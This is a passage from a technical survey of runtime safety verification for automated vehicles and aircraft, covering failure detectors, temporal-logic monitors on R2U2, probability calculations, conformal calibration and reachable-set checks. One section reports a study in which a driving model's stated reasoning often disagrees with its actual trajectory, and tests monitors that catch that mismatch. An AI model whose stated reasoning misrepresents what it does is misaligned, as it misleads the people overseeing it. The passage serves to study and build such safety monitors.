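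Internal signals could help an operator most by identifying what is going wrong, but so far they do this poorly in unfamiliar situations. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested several versions of a detector that identifies the type of failure. One version was right in 39% of cases on familiar simulated tasks and 26% on new ones, where guessing would be right in 14%. On a real robot, its accuracy fell from 57% to 16%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

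Replacing the predictor is also harder, because a detector trained on the old network's internal features has to be retrained on the new network's features before it can be calibrated. The detector cannot work with a physics model, which has no hidden layers to read.

Engineers can use the network's internal signals and keep the black-box guarantee if they estimate the expected error from those signals and scale each calibration error by that estimate. The bound is then larger on flights where the network's uncertainty appears high. If a signal is useless, the bound is less informative but still valid.

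### Monitors that compare stated reasoning with the trajectory

Some driving models generate reasoning text that describes their planned actions before they generate a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines whether a monitor can use this text as a requirement. The study collected 150 pairs of reasoning text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds ahead.

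Human annotators judged the reasoning reliable in 100 of the 150 pairs. Most of the other 50 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as calling a vehicle in the next lane the lead vehicle. Reliability was 81% for lane keeping but only 38% for lane changes. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

Seven of the 26 inconsistent trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. The best monitor used a language model that received the text, the planned positions and the car's offset from the lane centre. Without the offset, following a bend could look like a lane change.

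This monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor that checked for other road users within two seconds' reach flagged four of the unsafe trajectories and raised 33 false alarms. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the best monitor flagged seven.

The check needs no hand-written formula and can detect a turn when the reasoning calls for going straight, which a rule about distance might miss. But Yu and colleagues tested it only on reasoning that people had already judged reliable, and a deployed monitor would have to assess reliability itself. The check also has no calibrated bound on its errors. It finds no mismatch when the reasoning and the trajectory agree on an unsafe manoeuvre, as in two of the nine unsafe cases. Catching such cases requires testing the trajectory against a separate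 safety requirement, such as a minimum distance.

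## Checking several predicted futures by a deadline on onboard computers

A car waiting at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on. Its past positions can look the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to predict which one the driver intends. A single forecast either covers only one manoeuvre or averages them into a path nobody would drive. Multimodal predictors therefore return several forecasts, ideally one for each plausible manoeuvre. For example, *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) sorts recorded trajectories into clusters of similar behaviour and generates one forecast per cluster.

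Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN-T*, measured how much extra forecasts help on recorded highway traffic. They counted how often no forecast came within 2 metres of a vehicle's true position after three seconds. With the larger of their two networks, this happened in 11.5% of cases with one forecast, 3.4% with six and 2.4% with twenty.

*Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Aurandt, Jones and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier that checks a requirement on several forecasts and returns a verdict by a fixed deadline. It extends a method for single forecasts that Zhang, Aurandt and colleagues tried on a quadcopter (*Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems with Real-Time Deadlines*).

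### A verdict in time to brake

If a car needs three seconds to stop, a warning two seconds before a collision comes too late. Aurandt and colleagues therefore give each requirement a deadline d, so that the verdict for a requirement taking effect at step i must be ready by step i + d. If d is positive, the monitor can wait for measurements, but if d is negative, the verdict is due before the requirement takes effect.

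The horizon is then H = L − d, where L is the formula length. In the F-16 example, d is 0. If the pilot needs the verdict one second earlier to have time to pull up, d is −100 and the horizon grows from 200 steps to 300. If d is at least L, the monitor needs no forecast.

The requirements are written in mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL). It has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" operators as STL, over bounded intervals of whole time steps, but it builds formulas from propositions that are either true or false, so there is no robustness score. A separate component turns measurements into propositions such as "the cars are more than 1.7 metres apart".

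Aurandt and colleagues illustrate the deadline with the formula G[0,3] a and d = −4. Let a mean that two cars are a safe distance apart. The verdict for i = 8 is due at step 4. The formula covers steps 8 to 11, so the monitor may need forecasts for steps 5 to 11, which is 3 − (−4) = 7 steps.

The monitor requests the predicted steps one at a time. Steps 5, 6 and 7 don't affect the verdict, but the predictor has to compute them to reach step 8. If the cars are too close at step 8 in any forecast, the verdict is false after four predicted steps. If they stay far enough apart in every forecast, the monitor needs all seven steps. At step 5, the verdict for i = 9 is due, so the monitor discards the old forecasts and requests new ones, which reach step 12 at most.

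The monitor uses every available measurement and as little prediction as possible, because measurements are usually more accurate. Stopping the prediction early also saves time if the predictor works step by step, but not if it is a network that outputs the whole path at once.

The deadline doesn't include computing time. If forecasting and checking take one full step, a verdict with d = −4 arrives only three steps ahead. To get all four steps, the engineers have to set d to −5, which lengthens the horizon to eight steps.

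### The algorithm on the R2U2 engine

The method runs on R2U2, short for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. According to Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025), in *R2U2 Playground*, this monitoring program has flown on aircraft and spacecraft and has run on robots. It stores a formula as a tree with the propositions at the bottom and the operators above them. Each part of the tree keeps its latest verdicts, with their time steps, in a small circular buffer. At every step, the algorithm works as follows:

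1. Update the tree with the new measurements. If this produces the verdict that is due, stop.
2. Otherwise, save the current positions in the buffers and make K copies of the observed part, one for each predicted future.
3. Get the next step of every future from the predictor and update the tree. Repeat until the verdict is known.
4. Restore the saved positions, so that the monitor never mistakes an old forecast for a measurement.

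A proposition counts as true at a step only if it is true in all K futures. This rule is cautious for "the cars are always apart", because a single unsafe future makes the verdict false.

Negation reverses this caution. Suppose an engineer defines the proposition "the cars collide" and requires that it never be true. With six futures, the proposition counts as true only if the cars collide in all six. If they collide in five, its negation counts as true and the requirement passes. As with worst-case scores, the engineer can fix this by rewriting the formula without "not", here with the proposition "the cars are apart".

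"Eventually" instead becomes too strict, because it requires a single step at which the proposition is true in every future. If a drone passes through a gate at step 10 in one future and at step 12 in the other, each future satisfies "eventually in the gate", but the verdict is false.

### Why multiplying over time steps goes wrong

Requiring safety in every predicted future can be too strict if some futures are very unlikely. Aurandt and colleagues therefore add a probability operator to MLTL and call the result predictive MLTL. The formula P0.95(G[0,3] a) requires that a hold throughout the interval [0,3] with a probability of at least 95%.

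For each step, the monitor adds up the probabilities of the futures in which a is true. It computes the probability of "A and B" as the product of the two probabilities, so the probability of "always a" is the product of these sums over all steps.

Multiplying the probabilities of safety at each step is correct only if the steps are independent, and the steps of a trajectory aren't. A car that has begun to turn left at one step is still turning left at the next. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one safe at all 30 predicted steps and the other unsafe at all of them. The true probability of safety is 0.5, but multiplying gives 0.5 to the power of 30, about one in a billion.

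Multiplying the per-step probabilities also changes what a threshold means. For a product over 30 equally safe steps to reach 0.90, each step must be safe with a probability of about 0.9965. If one predicted future has a probability of 0.4% and is unsafe at every step, each step is safe with a probability of at most 0.996, so P0.90 fails even if all the other futures, with a combined probability of 99.6%, are safe.

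For "always", the rule is mostly conservative. The probability of a violation at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps, and this sum is at most −ln(product). If the product is 0.90 or more, the true probability of safety is at least 1 + ln(0.90), or 89.5%, assuming the forecast probabilities are right.

For "eventually", however, the rule can overestimate the probability of success. It multiplies the probabilities of failure at each step and subtracts the product from one. Suppose a crossing car leaves the lane at once in one of two equally likely futures and never leaves it in the other. The probability that the lane becomes clear is 0.5, but the rule gives a value within a billionth of 1. A car that relied on this value would drive into an occupied lane half the time.

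Moving the probability operator inside the formula doesn't help. G[0,30] P0.90(a) avoids multiplying probabilities over time because it tests each step separately, but it can pass even when every predicted future contains a collision. For example, if ten equally likely futures each contain one collision, all at different steps, every step is still safe with a probability of at least 90%.

The correct calculation evaluates the whole formula on each future separately, then adds the probabilities of the futures that satisfy it. In the example with two futures of 30 steps, this gives 0.5.

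### Two cars that react to each other

When two vehicles are involved, the method also multiplies the probabilities of their predicted futures to get the probability of each pair. In one of their case studies, Aurandt and colleagues require that two cars stay more than 1.7 metres apart for three seconds with a probability of at least 90%. The mmTransformer network predicts six futures for each car, which makes 36 pairs. In their example, the network assigns a probability of 97% to a left turn across the other car's path, so the verdict on the requirement is false.

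However, drivers react to one another. If each of two cars is equally likely to go first or give way, multiplying their separate probabilities gives a 25% chance that both go at once, although one would nearly always yield. A network that predicts the whole scene jointly can account for this and may also be faster. In *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025), recombining separate forecasts into scenes took nearly twice as long as using a network of the same design trained on whole scenes.

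### Correct relative to the forecasts

Aurandt and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns "true" exactly when the joined trajectories satisfy the formula under the paper's rules. The proof does not cover whether any forecast comes true, and they note that the verdict is "only as accurate as the prediction".

They considered six networks, each predicting six futures per vehicle. They report that in 15.4% of test cases, none of mmTransformer's six futures ended within 2 metres of the vehicle's true position after three seconds. The best network missed in 12.5% of cases. A miss does not always change the verdict, but misses mean that a 90% probability calculated from these futures is not the vehicle's actual chance of being safe.

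Conformal calibration can supply the missing error bound. The direct method works with any fixed rule for computing the predicted score, so the engineers can score an STL requirement on each of the K futures and use the lowest score. They then calibrate the error of that score as before. The measured errors include the effect of futures that the predictor missed.

Another option is to keep the true-or-false propositions but make their thresholds stricter. For each calibration run, the engineers compute a single score, covering all steps, for how far the true trajectory was from the nearest of the K futures. The true trajectory stays within the resulting radii of at least one future with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the stricter requirement holds in every future, the true trajectory meets the original requirement with at least that probability.

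With the networks of 2024, the required margin is large. Since mmTransformer missed by more than 2 metres in 15.4% of cases, a radius that covers 95% of similar cases must exceed 2 metres at the third second. The predicted positions of two cars would then have to be more than 3.7 metres apart instead of 1.7, even if only one car's position were uncertain. The centres of two cars in neighbouring lanes are often closer than that, so the verifier would withhold confirmation in ordinary traffic.

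Cairoli and colleagues sort the futures from their generator by manoeuvre and give each group its own conformal interval for the robustness score, with a coverage target of 90%. In their junction example, a car may go straight or turn left, but a right turn would take it the wrong way down a one-way street. A single interval would have to cover all three manoeuvres, so it could not show that going straight or turning left is safe, or that turning right is unsafe.

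For the one-way rule, using separate intervals for each manoeuvre reduced their total width from 15.4 to 7.4 and correctly identified only the right turn as unsafe. For a rule about distance to another car, which every manoeuvre satisfied, the separate intervals were 18% wider in total than the single one. Coverage for one manoeuvre was only 86.6%. In a navigation task with two rarely used routes, some intervals were infinitely wide because there was too little data on those routes.

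Separate intervals are most useful when the car is choosing its own manoeuvre. When another driver is choosing, it is uncertain which interval applies, so a cautious monitor has to require safety for every plausible manoeuvre.

### Memory and computing time in 2024

The buffers in the earlier single-forecast version grew with the horizon. Aurandt and colleagues showed that buffers need to be less than twice as large as they would be without forecasts, however far ahead the monitor looks. The formula G[0,30] a takes 10 bytes at any deadline. Adding the probability operator raises this to 389 bytes if no forecast is needed and at most 749 otherwise, because the monitor has to store a probability for every step of the interval. The largest formula they list needs 1,551 bytes.

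These figures suggest that the correct probability calculation would be feasible onboard. Evaluating G[0,30] a separately on 36 futures would take 360 bytes of buffers, less than half of the 749 bytes. The predictor needs far more memory than the monitor in any case. Even the smaller network of Duan and colleagues uses up to 276 megabytes.

Aurandt and colleagues measured computing times on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. Their first case study was a simulated race between two one-tenth-scale cars, with a control step every 50 milliseconds. A Monte Carlo predictor generated the opponent's futures by feeding random speeds and steering angles into a simple vehicle model. The verdict was due 15 steps ahead, which required forecasts of up to 30 steps.

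R2U2 took 0.759 milliseconds to check 36 futures of 30 steps each. The Monte Carlo predictor took 0.69 milliseconds to generate six futures of that length. Even 216 futures fitted within the 50-millisecond deadline. But 30 steps of this race last 1.5 seconds, and Aurandt and colleagues consider physics-based forecasts valid for less than a second.

The second case study used the six networks on recorded city traffic from Miami and Pittsburgh. The recordings have ten readings a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each check. None of the networks met this limit on the Xavier NX when predicting 16 vehicles, and most needed a desktop graphics processor to do so. For a single vehicle, the fastest network was mmTransformer at 37.8 milliseconds, 55 times as long as the Monte Carlo predictor took.

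All these times are 90th percentiles, so at ten checks a second, about one check every second takes longer. A monitor that must never miss a deadline has to be designed for the longest possible time, which the study doesn't report for the networks. Locating the car, detecting other vehicles and planning also have to fit into the same 100 milliseconds.

### Faster predictors and larger models since then

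By 2026, small predictors met the limit on onboard computers. Kim, Neff and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeVTP*, also used the Xavier NX and measured average times of 12 to 19 milliseconds, depending on the network version and power setting. They limited each vehicle to its 16 nearest neighbours, which caps how much dense traffic can slow the network down. Their network outputs a whole path as one smooth curve instead of computing it step by step.

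Their times include working out which vehicles may interact and turning the curve back into positions. Work outside the network accounts for 25 to 35% of the total time on such boards, but many papers leave it out. *SHARP* (2026), for instance, times only the network to compare designs fairly. It also points out that predicting a single vehicle is a poor test of performance in real traffic, where a car has to predict many at once.

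But the network of Kim and colleagues predicts only one future per vehicle. They list turns and lane changes among its typical failures because several futures are plausible there. So its speed doesn't solve the problem at the junction.

Duan and colleagues' network predicts six futures per vehicle. They tested it on the Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board. With 20 vehicles, their small network took 14.6 milliseconds, and HiVT, one of the networks that had missed the limit in 2024, took 49.6 milliseconds. HiVT's improvement reflects the board, less precise arithmetic and any differences between the two test setups.

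The small network took 13.4 milliseconds to predict one future and only 17.6 to predict twenty. Adding vehicles increased the time more, from 11.2 milliseconds for five to 18.4 for thirty. Small differences between networks are weak evidence that one is faster, because the paper gives both 52.6 and 65.2 milliseconds for one competing network with 20 vehicles on the same board.

Much larger models have meanwhile come into use for driving and robotics, and they are slower:

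- *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports 90 milliseconds on the AGX Orin for a predictor based on a language model. That leaves 10 of the 100 milliseconds for everything else.
- *Trailblazer-F* (2026) speeds up two large driving models on the same board. One still takes 0.87 seconds on average, down from 1.7, and the other 3.7 seconds, down from 5.1.
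- *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates at least 340 milliseconds for its model on the newer AGX Thor. This is a theoretical minimum, calculated from the number of operations and the amount of data the chip has to move. On a desktop graphics card the same calculation gives 108 milliseconds, while the measured time was 225, so the real time on the Thor is probably well above 340.

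At ten steps a second, 3.7 seconds of computing moves the deadline 37 steps earlier and requires the predictor to forecast 37 steps further ahead. The networks in the 2024 study forecast only 30 steps, so their forecasts would be out of date before the verifier reached a verdict. A verifier that depends on short warnings needs one of the small predictors, even if a large model drives the car.

### Errors in the monitor's own code

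Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, rewrote R2U2 from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. On four sets of formulas, the new version was 1.5 to 10.5 times as fast and needed between a third and two thirds of the buffer memory. On a microcontroller running at 48 megahertz, it took 2.5 to 8 milliseconds on average to process a set of 16 to 35 formulas without forecasts.

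While writing out the proofs for this version, they found several errors in the old one. One error made the program report a buffer as empty if the read and write positions coincided during a read, so a buffer with a single slot never returned a verdict. Some of the errors had been fixed over the years, but version 3.0 still gave each buffer two unnecessary slots, which hid the remaining problem.

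An automatic checker also found places where adding or multiplying whole numbers could give a result larger than the program can store. By default, such a result wraps around, so a very large distance could become negative. The new version instead caps the result at the largest number it can store and sets a warning flag.

The checker confirmed the code of 25 operators. It could not handle some parts of the program, including decimal numbers, so Aurandt and colleagues also tested the future-time operators exhaustively. The paper does not list the probability operator, so engineers who need it have to verify its code separately. Even if that code is correct, it will multiply the probabilities of dependent steps as if the steps were independent.

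## Checking against sets of reachable states

A predictor that returns six futures can still miss the one that happens. A verifier can avoid this risk by checking the plan against another road user's reachable set, which is every state that road user can get to within a given time under stated limits on speed, acceleration and steering. It accepts the plan only if the plan stays clear of the whole set. The check relies on these limits instead of calibration data, and changing the predictor doesn't affect the result because the check doesn't use one.

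### Braking and accelerating on a straight road

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², and never exceeds 24 m/s. Under full braking it stops after 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. Under full acceleration it reaches its top speed after half a second and 11 metres, then holds that speed.

| Time (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least distance travelled (m) | 16 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
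| Distance at constant speed (m) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Greatest distance travelled (m) | 23 | 47 | 71 | 95 |

These two manoeuvres bound the car's position under every other mixture of braking and accelerating, because extra acceleration at one moment can't leave the car further back later. The verifier therefore needs only two calculations to cover infinitely many possible trajectories. If the car's position and speed are uncertain, the lower limit starts from the rearmost position and lowest speed, and the upper limit starts from the foremost position and highest speed.

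A second car follows 30 metres behind, also at 20 metres a second. The leading car may stop with its rear end 55 metres ahead of where the follower is now. At constant speed the follower would reach that point in 2.75 seconds, so the verifier rejects a plan to drive on for four seconds. It accepts a plan to drive on for one second and then brake at 8 m/s², because the follower stops after 45 metres, 10 metres before that point. A second later the verifier can run the same check from the new positions.

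The upper limit matters to a driver who wants to turn across the first car's path. If the turn takes four seconds and the paths cross 90 metres ahead of the first car, a constant-speed forecast puts that car 10 metres short of the crossing point. The reachable set extends 5 metres past the crossing point, so the verifier rejects the turn.

### Verifying each plan during the drive

Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, extended this calculation to two dimensions and tested it on a real car. They also computed a reachable set for the automated car itself, because rough ground, wind and sensor noise push it off its planned path. A fixed safety margin would be a poor substitute, because a car can stray more than a metre from its path in an evasive manoeuvre, and even a smaller margin can rule out driving through a narrow gap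 between parked cars. The verifier accepts a plan if the area the car may occupy never overlaps the area other road users may occupy. It compares these areas over whole time intervals rather than at single instants, so it doesn't miss collisions between samples.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The sensors detect every road user who matters, with known limits on the measurement error.
- The models include every behaviour the verifier has to allow for if the car is not to cause a crash.
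- The limits on noise and disturbances always hold, or hold with a known probability.
- Other road users obey the traffic rules until the sensors show otherwise.

Under these assumptions the car never causes a collision, a property called legal safety. Another road user can still hit it, for instance from behind in a traffic jam.

A collision-free plan can still end where a crash is unavoidable. Althoff and Dolan therefore accept only plans that finish with a verified stop in a safe place. While the car follows one such plan, the verifier checks the next. If the check fails, the car stays on the old plan, which ends in a stop.

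In tests on a former steelworks site in Pittsburgh, a modified Cadillac made 27 double lane changes at 7.5 metres a second. The obstacle and the two other vehicles were simulated, so a failure could not cause a real crash. When an oncoming vehicle was 110 to 120 metres away, the verifier accepted the plan to pass the obstacle. At 85 to 95 metres it rejected the plan, and the car would have followed its earlier plan and stopped behind the obstacle. In a third scenario, the oncoming vehicle left its lane 5.9 seconds into the manoeuvre. The verifier then no longer assumed that this vehicle would stay in its lane, and confirmed that the car could stop before the two could collide.

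The drives tested the calculation against a real car's motion, but the traffic was invented, so they could not test the limits on other drivers. The limits on the car's own disturbances were also provisional, and Althoff and Dolan left validating them in extensive test drives to future work. They set the limits on position and heading errors at three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of readings if the errors are normally distributed. Over several hundred readings, at least one will probably fall outside these limits. The car may still stay within its computed set when that happens, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

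Checking the 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop. If a child steps into the street, the result has to be ready within about 0.1 seconds, so Althoff and Dolan planned to verify a few evasive manoeuvres in advance and store them. Christian Pek, who has worked on several of these methods, also lists computation speed among the reasons online verification was not ready for vehicles, since some planners revise their plans 20 times a second or more.

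Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put the check in a separate layer between the planner and the controller. The layer needs only the planned trajectory and the detected obstacles, so engineers can replace the planner, even with a learned one, without repeating the safety argument. *SanDRA* applies the same kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model. It also predicts the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to account for interaction, but relies on the reachable sets for safety.

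### Whether the sets block ordinary driving

In the braking example, the range of possible positions widens from 7 metres after one second to 70 metres after four. Pek and colleagues concede that over a long horizon such sets may block the whole drivable area. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on recorded city traffic in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*. A worst-case reachable set, computed from limits on the other vehicle's controls, flagged 44% of safe plans in Singapore and 45% in Boston, so a car that braked for every flagged plan would be unusable.

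But that set used no traffic rules, and adding them can make it much smaller. Althoff and Dolan assume that vehicles don't reverse in a lane, leave the road, enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic or accelerate beyond a chosen speed, such as 20% above the limit. When the sensors detect a road user breaking a rule, the verifier drops that rule for that road user only. Engineers can start with a few rules and add more later, because leaving a rule out only enlarges the set.

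*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes the set of behaviours that are legal from start to finish. This set contains every legal behaviour but is smaller than a set computed first and then stripped of the forbidden parts of the road, so it leaves the automated car more room. For example, suppose a car is behind a slow truck where passing is forbidden. Deleting the opposite lane from a finished set still leaves the road in front of the truck in the set, although the car can reach it only by passing illegally.

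Pedestrians often break traffic rules. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues first assume that a pedestrian stays on the pavement or uses a crossing with right of way. If the pedestrian is too close to the road to stop in time, the reachable set extends onto the road. If the pedestrian is already crossing elsewhere, the set includes a two-metre-wide corridor straight across the road. The default limits are 2 m/s for speed and 0.6 m/s² for acceleration, and the program raises them when it measures higher values.

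One test applied the limits on speed and acceleration, without the traffic rules, to 11 recorded pedestrians. All the recorded positions lay inside the predicted sets for the next two seconds. But the pedestrians were all walking, and their measured speeds were uncertain by up to 1.5 metres a second, which alone can push the edge of a set out by 3 metres in two seconds. The acceleration limit allows a pedestrian who is standing still to move only 1.2 metres in that time, so a child who starts to run may leave the set before the program has measured the new speed.

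The other way to keep the sets small is to verify less of the plan. Pek and colleagues check only the first part of the intended trajectory and a fail-safe manoeuvre that would follow it, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder. The rest of the plan can rely on an ordinary forecast, because the car will verify that part before driving it. Many long plans that initially fail the check pass it soon afterwards, when new measurements have narrowed down what other road users can do.

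The harder the car brakes in an emergency stop, the shorter the verified part of its trajectory can be. In the example with two cars, braking at 8 m/s² requires a verified horizon of 3.5 seconds and a gap of at least 20 metres. At 4 m/s², the follower needs 6 seconds and 45 metres. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off, in which a comfortable emergency stop lengthens the horizon and enlarges the sets, making the car more likely to drive too cautiously.

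The strongest claim that these measures suffice is about the method in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), which verifies legal safety in urban traffic. The Technical University of Munich reports in *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that simulations modelled closely on everyday traffic showed no loss of driving performance. This is the developers' own assessment, and in a simulation they also decide how often other drivers exceed the limits.

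### Sets taken from a predictor's output

Worst-case sets include behaviour that rarely occurs, such as a car that is waiting at a red light and suddenly accelerates through it. A trained predictor has learned that this is unlikely. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, FORCE-OPT, therefore extracts the reachable set from the predictor's output and corrects it with recorded errors.

The predictor must return a Gaussian mixture for every future step. The mixture lists possible manoeuvres, called modes, and gives each a probability, an expected position and a covariance matrix that describes the spread around that position. The LSTM that forecasts a single series of altitudes doesn't provide this, and neither does a network that returns only six paths. An engineer could estimate a spread for each path from separate recordings and use the calibration to correct its size.

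FORCE-OPT draws an ellipse around each expected position. In two dimensions, an ellipse of size c contains a share 1 − exp(−c/2) of its own mode's probability, and its area is proportional to c. The program chooses the sizes that make the total area smallest while satisfying

p₁(1 − exp(−c₁/2)) + p₂(1 − exp(−c₂/2)) + … ≥ q

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the modes and q is the share to be covered. This problem is convex and therefore quick to solve.

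Suppose a car goes straight with a probability of 90% and turns with a probability of 10%, both with the same spread, and q is 95%. The total area is smallest when 2.5 percentage points of probability are left out from each mode. The ellipse for going straight then contains 97% of its mode, and the one for turning contains 75%. If the turn has a probability of only 2%, the total area is smallest with no ellipse for the turn.

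To calibrate the ellipses, the engineers find the factor by which they would have to multiply the covariances in each recorded case for the ellipses to reach the true position. They rank these factors and use the usual rank argument to choose one for each future step. The chosen factor enlarges the remaining ellipses but leaves the sizes c unchanged, so it can't restore a turn that the program has left out.

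The predictor in the experiments was badly overconfident. With five modes, the factor was 1.9 at the first future step and 31.7 at the sixth, which makes the ellipses at the sixth step 5.6 times as long and wide. With one mode, the factor at the sixth step was 53.4. Extra modes reduced the factor because one of them was often nearer to the true position than the most likely mode was.

A Bayesian filter then adjusts the sets during the drive. It estimates the probability that the predictor is reliable, and lowers it when the other vehicle's observed movement fits the forecasts poorly. One version enlarges the covariances as this probability falls. Two others replace the ellipses when it drops below 0.75, one with a worst-case set and the other with a less conservative set whose control limits come from the predictor. All three respond only after a forecast has been wrong, so none helps with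 a driver's first unexpected move.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained the predictor on traffic in Singapore and tested it there and in Boston, with 35,220 calibration cases. The recordings contain no collisions, so the researchers created unsafe plans by altering the automated car's trajectory to meet another vehicle where their paths came closest.

| Set used for the check | False alarms, Singapore | Missed, Singapore | False alarms, Boston | Missed, Boston | Time (s) |
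|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own 99% regions | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 51.9% | 0.001 |
| Calibrated region around the likeliest path | 31.1% | 0% | 36.4% | 9.3% | 0.005 |
| FORCE-OPT | 8.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 0.022 |
| FORCE-OPT, widened by the filter | 15.6% | 0% | 9.2% | 7.4% | 0.023 |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to predicted limits | 13.4% | 0% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 0.210 |
| FORCE-OPT, switching to worst case | 24.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.079 |
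| Worst case only | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% | 0.056 |

Without calibration, the predictor's regions missed a third of the unsafe plans even in the city it was trained on. FORCE-OPT caught nearly all of them there, with far fewer false alarms than a calibrated region around a single path. In Boston, switching to predicted limits gave the best balance between missed unsafe plans and false alarms, but each check takes 0.21 seconds, which is too slow to run ten a second.

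The differences in missed plans are uncertain. The percentages match 33 unsafe cases in Singapore and 54 in Boston, or multiples of these numbers. If there were only 33, finding no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 9%.

FORCE-OPT also covered only 90% of the recorded trajectories in Singapore, although the target was 95%. A likely reason is that the engineers calibrated each of the six steps separately instead of giving each trajectory a single score.

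### Extrapolating a smooth trajectory

An aircraft can't change its vertical speed instantly, so its recent altitudes limit where it can be next. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024), Henzinger and colleagues use Taylor's formula to forecast future states from past ones, and bound the error based on how smooth the motion is. Their method needs no model of the system or training data.

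The simplest version extends a straight line through the last two readings. Let x be the altitude, τ the time between readings and m the number of steps ahead. The estimated slope and the forecast are

slope = (x(t) − x(t − τ)) / τ

forecast = x(t) + mτ × slope

Suppose the vertical acceleration never exceeds M in either direction. The error has two sources:

1. The slope is an average over the last interval. It can differ from the current vertical speed by at most Mτ/2, and over a forecast time of mτ this adds up to at most Mmτ²/2.
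2. The vertical speed can change after the forecast begins. This can move the aircraft by at most M(mτ)²/2 from a straight line.

Together they give

error ≤ Mτ² × m(m + 1)/2

For the F-16, τ is 0.01 seconds. If M is 50 m/s², about five times gravity, the bound is 6 metres after half a second, 25 metres after one second and 100 metres after two. The check therefore cannot confirm the next two seconds of level flight at 800 metres, because 800 − 100 is below 750. Nearly all of the bound comes from what the aircraft may do next, so more frequent readings hardly reduce it.

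More frequent readings can make the forecast worse if they are noisy. When readings are a hundredth of a second apart, an error of 10 centimetres in each altitude can add 40 metres to the error in the two-second forecast, because the line extends a small error in slope over 200 steps. With readings a tenth of a second apart, the same noise adds only 4 metres, while the error bound for exact readings rises from 100 to 105 metres.

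Straight-line forecasts also ignore a manoeuvre that has already begun. Suppose an aircraft at 900 metres is sinking at 100 metres a second and pulling up at 40 m/s². The forecast height in two seconds is 700 metres, but the aircraft will be at 780 if the pull-up continues. Another aircraft is in level flight at 760 metres, and its downward acceleration has just reached 10 m/s². It will be at 740 metres in two seconds if that acceleration continues, but the straight-line forecast stays at 760 and shows no danger. Adding the estimated acceleration to the forecast corrects both cases. The error bound then requires a limit on how fast the acceleration can change, which an abrupt control input may exceed. The acceleration estimate is also far more sensitive to noise.

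Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on a small racing car and a simulated F-16. They compared it with time to collision, a common measure in automated driving that assumes constant velocity, and therefore straight-line motion. They found that using velocity alone can be too cautious and can also produce wrong predictions.

### Estimating what the pilot is doing

Reachable sets also shrink if the verifier can estimate the current control input. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis* (Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2020) estimates a drone's turn rate, which the verifier can't measure directly, from the drone's recent positions and velocities. It uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each possible turn rate, then looks up a precomputed reachable set for each one. If the model is right, the total probability of the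 turn rates whose sets touch an obstacle is an upper bound on the probability of a collision.

They replayed 200 segments of a recorded flight with imaginary obstacles and raised an alarm when the limit reached 95%. The method caught every collision two, four and six seconds ahead. It raised no false alarms at two seconds, but at six seconds it raised one for nearly every obstacle 50 metres from the flight path. Each check took about 0.1 seconds.

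Sampling possible flights instead caught only 3 to 5% of the collisions six seconds ahead. The 95% threshold probably explains part of this, because a realistic estimate of the chance of hitting a five-metre obstacle that far ahead would seldom be that high.

### What replaces the calibration data

| Method | What it relies on | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Dolan | limits on motion, noise and disturbances; traffic rules; complete detection | none |
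| Chou and colleagues | a vehicle model, known measurement noise, a limit on how fast the turn rate changes | none |
| Henzinger and colleagues | a limit on how abruptly the motion can change | none |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | a predictor that returns a distribution for every step | cases from the same pool as those in deployment |

Methods that use no calibration data do not allow for exceptions to their assumed limits. If a leading car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops after 20 metres and is outside the set that the verifier checked. As long as the limits hold, however, the guarantee applies to the drive in progress rather than to an average over many drives.

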